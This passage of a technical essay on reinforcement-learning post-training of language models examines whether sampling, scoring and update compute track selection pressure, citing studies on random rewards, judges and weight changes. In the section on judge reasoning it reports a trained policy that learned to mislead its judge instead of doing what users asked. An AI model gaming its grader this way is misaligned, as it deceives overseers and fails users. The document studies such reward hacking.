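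A more accurate checker strengthens selection for correct answers, because less of each update goes to rewarding mistakes. But it doesn't make the advantages larger. In a large group with normalised scores, the average squared advantage is 1 whether the scores come from a perfect checker, a faulty one or a coin flip. Accurate scoring doesn't always take much compute. On a problem with a single numerical answer, a string match can be more reliable than a judge that writes 5,000 tokens.

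### Scale, spread and normalisation

The table gives the median exercise's two passes and six failures on three different scales.

| Scores for a pass and a failure | Advantages | Advantages divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.75 and −0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 10 and 0 | +7.5 and −2.5 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | +0.0075 and −0.0025 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

Without the division, the second row produces an update ten times as large as the first row's and a thousand times as large as the third's. A developer can get that tenfold increase by editing one line of the reward function. With the division, as in the original GRPO, the three rows produce the same update.

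The division also limits the effect of any one score. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that in a group of G answers no normalised advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for eight answers. If a faulty reward model gives one of the eight an extremely high score, that answer's advantage approaches 2.6 and each of the others is near −0.4, however good it is. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, the advantages preserve only which answer scored higher.

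Dropping the division can weaken selection pressure considerably. When only one answer in a group passes, it shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of three in a group of 8, and by up to a factor of ten in groups of 64 to 128, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Dividing by the standard deviation σ of a problem's scores also changes how pressure is distributed among problems. With pass/fail scores, the size of a problem's update in GRPO is proportional to σ, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), and would be proportional to σ² without the division. A problem that the policy solves half the time therefore gets an update about 5 times as large as one it solves 1% of the time, or about 25 times as large if the trainer doesn't divide. For large groups, *SocialRL* (2026) shows that the division changes only the length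 of a prompt's gradient.

None of these choices takes noticeable compute, and neither does a method Liu and colleagues used to get finer scores. Their judges rated answers from 0 to 9, and the trainer averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the judge gave it. This makes ties rarer without another pass through the judge.

### Training on coin flips

Random scores provide a control because they leave a run's compute about the same but carry no information about the quality of the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and varied only the rule for awarding a score of 1. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

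| What earned a score of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, as the instructions required | 13.8 |

Only the coin flip removes all the information from the reward. The wrong answers were often close to the right ones, so rewarding them still favoured reasoning that was mostly sound, and the box rule selected for a format.

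Other models responded differently. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every rule except the coin flip, which had less consistent effects. OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat under the uninformative rules and improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rules. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from the uninformative rules on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended. They changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, well short of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

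When scores are coin flips, the idealised equation for selection predicts no change, because every answer has the same expected score. In a real run the groups are small, so each update favours some answers by luck. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that in groups of 16, advantages from coin flips have an average magnitude of about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 that normalisation allows. Random scores therefore produce policy updates of ordinary strength in directions unrelated to correctness. Biologists call the equivalent process in small populations genetic drift.

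### Why did accuracy rise?

Drift alone should lower accuracy as often as it raises it. Shao and colleagues looked for a bias toward higher accuracy and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Training with coin flips as rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of solution had kept their accuracy, that shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49% to about 59%, which is a little under half of the gain.

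Their explanation for the shift is clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how much one round can gain by changing a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, it works as follows:

- Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further positive advantages have no effect on it. Negative ones still do, so the average push is downward.
- Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only positive advantages still have an effect, so the average push is upward.
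- A token that starts at 85% can never rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%. It can get the upward push but never the downward one.

Clipping would therefore make common habits more common, regardless of the scores. In support, Shao and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise steadily in runs without clipping, but went up or down by chance depending on the random seed. They first offered this effect of clipping as a hypothesis. In the February 2026 revision, they present it as the explanation and say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

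Chen, Li and colleagues disagree. In their replication, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and runs without clipping often improved while runs with it sometimes declined. They also calculate that the clipping term is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. That calculation is less persuasive than the runs, because the rest of the update averages to zero, while a small bias that always points the same way can add up.

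Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because few of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce few wrong ones. They did find gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, but no gains of similar size in a smaller Qwen model. But as Shao and colleagues had already noted, if most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalised ones. By Chen, Li and colleagues' own formula, the average push toward right answers is zero at every level of accuracy. The formula better explains why strong models have steadier training runs than why they improve.

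In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains to memorization. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

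Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much better before training without the chat template, and that much of its apparent improvement came from adapting to the template. Shao and colleagues themselves raised its score by 15 points, with no training, by making each answer begin with a sentence about using Python. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, whose starting scores differ from official or standardised ones. They argue that RL should at least beat better prompting alone.

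*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether compute or the starting model matters. It compares two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Both trained for 500 updates on the same stored rollouts with the same random scores. With rollouts from the earlier version, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on average for the earlier model and 4.5 for the later one. With rollouts from the later version, it rose by 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

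Each pair had equal compute of every kind and equal scores, yet the results differed several-fold. Mao and colleagues also report gains on synthetic problems, which memorizing a benchmark cannot explain. Their most striking figure, a rise from 13.5% to 80%, is the best of 16 runs. Picking the best run by its accuracy is itself selection for correct answers, so the averages are better evidence.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the dispute open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Whichever side is right, a 29-point benchmark gain under correct rewards is not evidence of 29 points' worth of selection for correct answers, since rewards assigned by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of that gain. Subtracting one gain from the other doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, because the two runs may have reached similar scores in different ways. Under correct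 rewards, for example, the share of solutions with code rose at first and later fell. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends routinely running controls like the coin-flip one.

### More reasoning by the judge

Liu and colleagues tested whether more scoring compute produces a better policy. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its ratings, trained policies against those judges, and had the gold judge rate the results.

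Judges that scored without reasoning first led to over-optimization at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The policies eventually earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge, while the gold judge's ratings rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When judges of 4 and 8 billion weights reasoned first, the gold judge's ratings kept rising.

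Liu and colleagues also compared 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning before giving a score. The gold judge generally preferred the policies trained with judges that wrote more.

The change was mainly in the direction of selection. The trainer normalised every judge's scores the same way, and the policies reached nearly the top of their own judge's scale with or without reasoning. They got there faster with the 43-token judge than with the 200-token one, even though the 43-token judge used less compute.

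The results also did not follow the amount of scoring compute. A judge with 14 billion weights that answers immediately takes more operations than one with 4 billion that first writes 982 tokens, as long as the prompt and answer together exceed about 400 tokens. Yet the gold judge gave a lower rating to the policy trained with the larger judge. Reasoning was not enough to prevent failure. Policies trained with small judges that had learned to reason through RL alone, without examples of the gold judge's reasoning, went wrong in the same way as policies trained with judges that did not reason.

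A process reward model, the kind that Wilhelm and Kao used, can change what training selects for without using more compute than an ordinary reward model of the same size. It can score the sound first half of a solution higher than the mistake that follows, whereas a single score for the whole answer reinforces or penalises both halves together.

Higher ratings from the gold judge did not always mean better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of their highest-rated policies and found that it had learned to consistently mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The same outputs also did well on a public benchmark that used a different model as judge. The additional scoring compute had made selection follow the gold judge's ratings more closely, including the mistaken ones.

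## Does the compute spent on weight updates track selection pressure?

Update compute tracks selection pressure fairly well within a fixed recipe, since only weight updates change the policy and each further update pushes it toward high-scoring answers. It is a poor measure for comparing different recipes. The compute in an update goes into calculating a direction for the weights, but how far they move in that direction depends on the learning rate, which can be changed without using any compute.

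### The case for counting updates

The policy changes only when the trainer uses the scores from sampled outputs to update the weights. In the idealised equation, selection pressure is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If a recipe fixes the step size and the number of tokens per step, update compute is proportional to the number of steps, and therefore to pressure. Running such a recipe for 800 steps instead of 400 doubles both update compute and pressure.

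Step sizes also vary less than they could, because large ones make RL unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on maths problems with GRPO, and learning rates above about 5×10⁻⁶ destabilised their runs. The number of updates would be a reasonable guide to selection pressure if all developers worked just below the same limit, but Miahi and Belilovsky used 3×10⁻⁶ for their main measurements and 1×10⁻⁶ for training spread over several machines, a threefold difference in step size for the same operations per token.

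### Changing one thing at a time

The table starts from an ordinary GRPO run and changes one setting in each row. The number and length of the rollouts stay the same.

| Change | Update FLOPs | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Set the learning rate to zero | Same | None |
| Double the learning rate | Same | About double |
| Weaken the KL penalty | Same | Higher, if the run is long enough |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | Same | Higher, if clipping had any effect |
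| Split each batch into four updates | Same | Up to four times as high |
| Stop dropping groups with equal rewards | Higher | No higher |
| Recalculate activations to save memory | A third higher | Same |
| Use a policy with ten times as many weights | Ten times as high | Same, for a step of the same size |

Even with a learning rate of zero, the trainer runs the forward and backward passes for every rollout and calculates the gradient, then multiplies it by zero. Many runs start with a learning rate close to zero. Miahi and Belilovsky raised theirs linearly from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. At the start, nearly every weight stayed the same, although each token took as many operations as at any later step. Together, those 20 steps moved the policy about half as far, in nominal step size, as 20 steps at the full rate.

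Doubling the learning rate doubles the cumulative step. In the pass/fail example, going from t = 2 to t = 4 raises the success rate from 45% to 86%. Real trainers mostly use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A weight then moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. The learning rate therefore becomes the main control on step size, and the reward scale has less effect. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten for the whole run, Adam cancels nearly all of the increase.

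Adam also explains the row about splitting batches. A trainer can pool 512 rollouts into one update or split them into four updates of 128 each. Both take the same number of passes, but splitting gives four steps, each about as large as the single pooled step. Smaller batches give noisier update directions, so some of the extra movement cancels out.

Changing the strength of the KL penalty doesn't change the compute per token, because the strength only multiplies a term the trainer has already calculated. A developer who removes the penalty altogether can also drop the reference model, which lowers the total from 10N to 8N per token. That run restrains selection less and also uses less compute.

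In a short run, the effect of the KL penalty can be hard to see. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give shorter answers, with four strengths of KL penalty. The mean KL divergence did not fall as the penalty rose. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, it was 0.86, 1.35, 1.59 and 1.38. These averages come from at most four runs each and vary widely. They also leave out runs in which the model learned to answer with short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened only under the two weakest penalties, so the comparison lacks the runs that best show what a weak penalty permits.

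Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, because the policy is still the one that generated the rollouts. It matters when the trainer makes several updates from one batch or uses old rollouts. Miahi and Belilovsky followed a common recipe that lets a token's probability rise by 28% before the limit applies, instead of the usual 20%. A token beyond its limit adds nothing to the gradient, but the trainer still processes it.

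A rollout with zero advantage also takes 6N operations per token if the trainer doesn't drop it, but its reward doesn't change the weights. In the coding run by Chen and colleagues, all 16 rollouts passed for 55% of the problems. A trainer that processed every rollout in such a run would use more than half of its update compute on zero gradients if the rollouts were about equally long.

### Reaching similar ends with other mixes

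Several methods favour high-scoring answers while spending much less compute on weight updates than GRPO, or none. The table gives operations per token for a policy with N weights, excluding scoring.

| Method | Sampling during training | Update | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 2N | 6N | – |
| DPO | – | 6N | 2N for the reference model |
| Best-of-n at answer time | – | – | 2N for each of n answers, at every use |
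| Evolution strategies | 2N | – | A few operations per weight, per copy |
| GRPO with low-rank adapters | 2N | About 4N | – |

DPO rests on the exponential formula for penalised RL, which works in both directions. A reward determines the best policy, and a policy implies the reward for which it would be best. For a pair with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the implied difference in reward is

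m = β [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))],

where π₀ is the reference model and β the strength of the KL penalty. The trainer adjusts the weights to raise log(1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)), the log-probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the observed preference.

The push on each pair is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical and m is zero, and about 0.05 when m reaches 3. A pair that the policy already separates that well gets about a tenth of the original push but takes just as many operations. In a long DPO run on a fixed dataset, later passes over the data can therefore apply far less pressure than the first for the same update compute. DPO does no sampling during training, but a model or person had to write the answers beforehand.

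Best-of-n applies selection without updating the weights, and whoever runs the model supplies the compute. Compared with giving a single answer, best-of-16 takes another 15 × 2N = 30N operations per answer token, plus scoring. A GRPO run of 1,000 updates on 512 rollouts each takes 8N operations per token on 512,000 rollouts. If answers and rollouts are equally long, the extra sampling, which a figure for training compute would leave out, exceeds the compute of the whole training run after about 137,000 questions.

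### Training without a backward pass

Evolution strategies are the sharpest counterexample, because they change the weights with no update compute in the usual sense. In each round, Qiu and colleagues made 30 copies of the policy and added different random noise to the weights of each. Every copy answered the training questions by always choosing its most likely next token, so that differences in reward came only from the noise. They normalised the 30 rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights then moved by the average of

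Zᵢεᵢ,

multiplied by a learning rate, where εᵢ is the noise added to copy i and Zᵢ its normalised reward.

They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. All methods got the same number of evaluations of training questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the GRPO figures are for the better of two group sizes.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
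|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. If answers were equally long, evolution strategies used between a fifth and a quarter of GRPO's operations, depending on whether GRPO used a reference model. Qiu and colleagues report that in most cases evolution strategies matched RL's final accuracy with less than 20% of the evaluations.

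These results cover one puzzle and come from the method's developers, although they tuned the learning rate and KL penalty separately for each RL run and used a single setting for their own method. The savings do not carry over to every task. In the comparison described earlier, on a 3-billion-weight model, evolution strategies took only somewhat fewer operations than GRPO.

In the conciseness experiment, one setting of evolution strategies, which uses no backward passes, reached a reward of 0.919 at a KL divergence of 0.81. The best GRPO setting reached a slightly lower reward, 0.911, and moved the model about twice as far, to a KL divergence of 1.59. Evolution strategies had no KL penalty, and none of its four runs produced meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the method's need for many noisy copies of the weights to score well together. They argue that when weights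 exploit a flaw in the reward, nearby weights usually score badly.

### Adapters

Low-rank adapters remove about a third of the update compute. Thinking Machines found that, with a few details set correctly, adapters learned as much from each example as full training did and reached the same final performance, as long as the dataset fit within what the adapter could store, which it usually does in post-training. Comparing the two runs by update FLOPs would therefore wrongly suggest that the adapter run applied about a third less selection pressure.

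Two adapters that take about the same number of operations per token can behave differently in RL. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary adapters with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly. PiSSA gave no obvious gain, and training with it often collapsed early when they raised the learning rate, as people commonly do to make adapters match full training.

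### Dividing a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao asked how much of a fixed budget should go to updates. They were interested in language models that plan or judge for robots, but used maths problems as a stand-in. They trained adapters on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights with GRPO, under three total budgets. To keep each run within its budget, they gave larger models and larger adapters fewer updates, ranging from 140 for the smallest model to about 10 for the largest.

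The main comparison kept the policy at 3 billion weights and varied the reward. It included 108 runs across four reward systems and another 27 using a real process reward model with 7 billion weights. The aim was to find the best update fraction for each reward, where the update fraction is updating's share of the total compute for sampling, scoring and updating. Saved models were then tested on 500 problems from two benchmarks, and for three of the rewards the same judge rated the quality of the reasoning. In the table, "low", "middle" and "high" refer to settings with different amounts of updating.

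| Reward | Best update fraction by training reward | Best setting by accuracy | Best setting by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.72 | High | – |
| Correct answer and format | 0.72 | Low and high tied | – |
| Partial credit | 0.72 | High | Middle |
| Imitation of a process reward model | 0.45 | High | Middle |
| Process reward model | 0.44 | High | Middle |

The best division of compute therefore depended on the reward and the test. The high setting usually produced the most correct answers, while the middle setting received the highest scores from the judge.

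The fractions may be a poor guide to what works best. Wilhelm and Kao do not state all their constants, but by the earlier estimate an adapter update in their runs takes at least 5.1N per token, against 2N for sampling. A run that trains once on every sampled token then has an update fraction of about 5.1/7.1, or 0.72, whatever the reward rule. Adding a 7-billion-weight reward model to a 3-billion-weight policy lowers the fraction to 15.3/35.3, or 0.43. Extra updates on fresh rollouts increase all the terms in proportion, so the fraction does not change.

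On this reading, the accounting produces values of roughly 0.72 and 0.44 for any such run. Leaving scoring out of the second total returns the update's share to 0.72. Wilhelm and Kao make part of this point when they warn that the lower fraction does not mean that process reward models need less learning. It is also odd that the imitation, which they describe as inexpensive, has almost the same fraction as what it imitates.

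The experiment was also limited to two rollouts per problem. With pass/fail scores, two answers differ at most half the time, so at least half of the update compute in those runs would have carried no signal unless the trainer dropped tied pairs. The experiment used only one model family and few random seeds. The best accuracies for the five rewards ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, a spread smaller than the standard error of about two points for 500 problems.

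In an appendix, Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict a run's reward from its update fraction by fitting straight lines and curves. On runs left out of the fit, the best predictor on average was a constant, which ignores the fraction. They attribute this to noise and to the mixing of model sizes. Their method for choosing how to divide compute, based on small pilot runs, correctly separated runs that do better with more updating from those that do better with less, but in the held-out test it did not beat the best reward from the pilot runs. Their recommendation to report sampling, scoring and update FLOPs separately doesn't depend on any of these results.

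### How far the weights move

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison of public models before and after training, found that RL had left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Both methods take about 6N operations per token for the update. The comparison seemed to show the reverse of what one might expect if update compute tracked pressure across methods, since heavily trained models would then have moved further from where they started.

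More training did not reliably change more weights. During one run of PRIME, an RL method with a process reward, the share of weights left unchanged fell slowly and levelled off near 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps, and 86% of its weights were unchanged at the end. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero is a far larger model and larger models tended to change a smaller share of their weights.

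The share of weights that changed depended more on how similar the training data was to the policy's own answers than on the KL penalty or the limit on gradient size. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged when the answers were similar to the policy's own, but only about 7% when they were not. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, leaving 91% unchanged when the model trained on its own correct answers. Removing the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

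Several groups then showed that "unchanged" partly reflects the format in which weights are stored. The models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. In their runs, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same 16-bit value afterwards. The trainer kept a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes added up.

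In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit arithmetic. The new models performed identically to the originals, but every weight changed. Zhu and colleagues changed most of the weights by raising the learning rate. The share of weights that change can therefore rise from a small fraction to nearly all without more update compute or better performance.

RL changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does, even at 16-bit precision. The original count treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than a fixed amount, which is unreliable in a format whose precision depends on the size of the number. Zhu and colleagues used a test equivalent to exact equality and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds fewer changed weights after RL, but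 like the original count it uses a fixed threshold.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is not the whole explanation, because different RL runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model, the weights changed by two runs overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Their figures also give some evidence that longer training changes more weights. A version of that model trained for over 3,000 steps had 38% of its weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% in three other versions. The long run also used a broader mixture of data, so its length may not be the only cause.

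### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training changes what models write. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, either with supervised fine-tuning or with GRPO, under dozens of settings. GRPO used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested each model on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less of their earlier ability and had a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

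Two differences could explain this. RL trains on the policy's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions.

| Method | Trains on the policy's own answers | Pushes down wrong answers | Movement for a given accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Small |
| Training on correct answers only | Yes | No | Small |
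| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Large |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | No | Yes | Large |

All four spend about 6N operations on each token they train on, so the size of the movement depended on who wrote the answers. One reason is that, among all distributions in which every answer passes, the closest to the starting policy is the starting policy restricted to its passing answers. The idealised pass/fail example also approaches this distribution as selection pressure grows. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, policy gradients converge to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the policy toward the distribution of its training examples, even if that is far from the starting policy.

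They confirmed this with a small network that classified digits as odd or even, a task on which many different answers count as correct. When they constructed labels as close as possible to the network's existing outputs, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. The supervised runs used the same type of update and differed only in their labels.

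In this small network, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting policy first in the divergence, the opposite order from a typical KL penalty. The usual order accounted for 93%. The RLHF Book quotes the 96% in describing the finding, but the figure for language models was 71%.

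Supervised fine-tuning on unscored answers applies no pressure toward high scores, yet it moved the policy further than RL did. The experiments therefore show that a policy can move without being selected for high scores. However, forgetting is different from selection pressure, and these models had equal accuracy, not equal compute.
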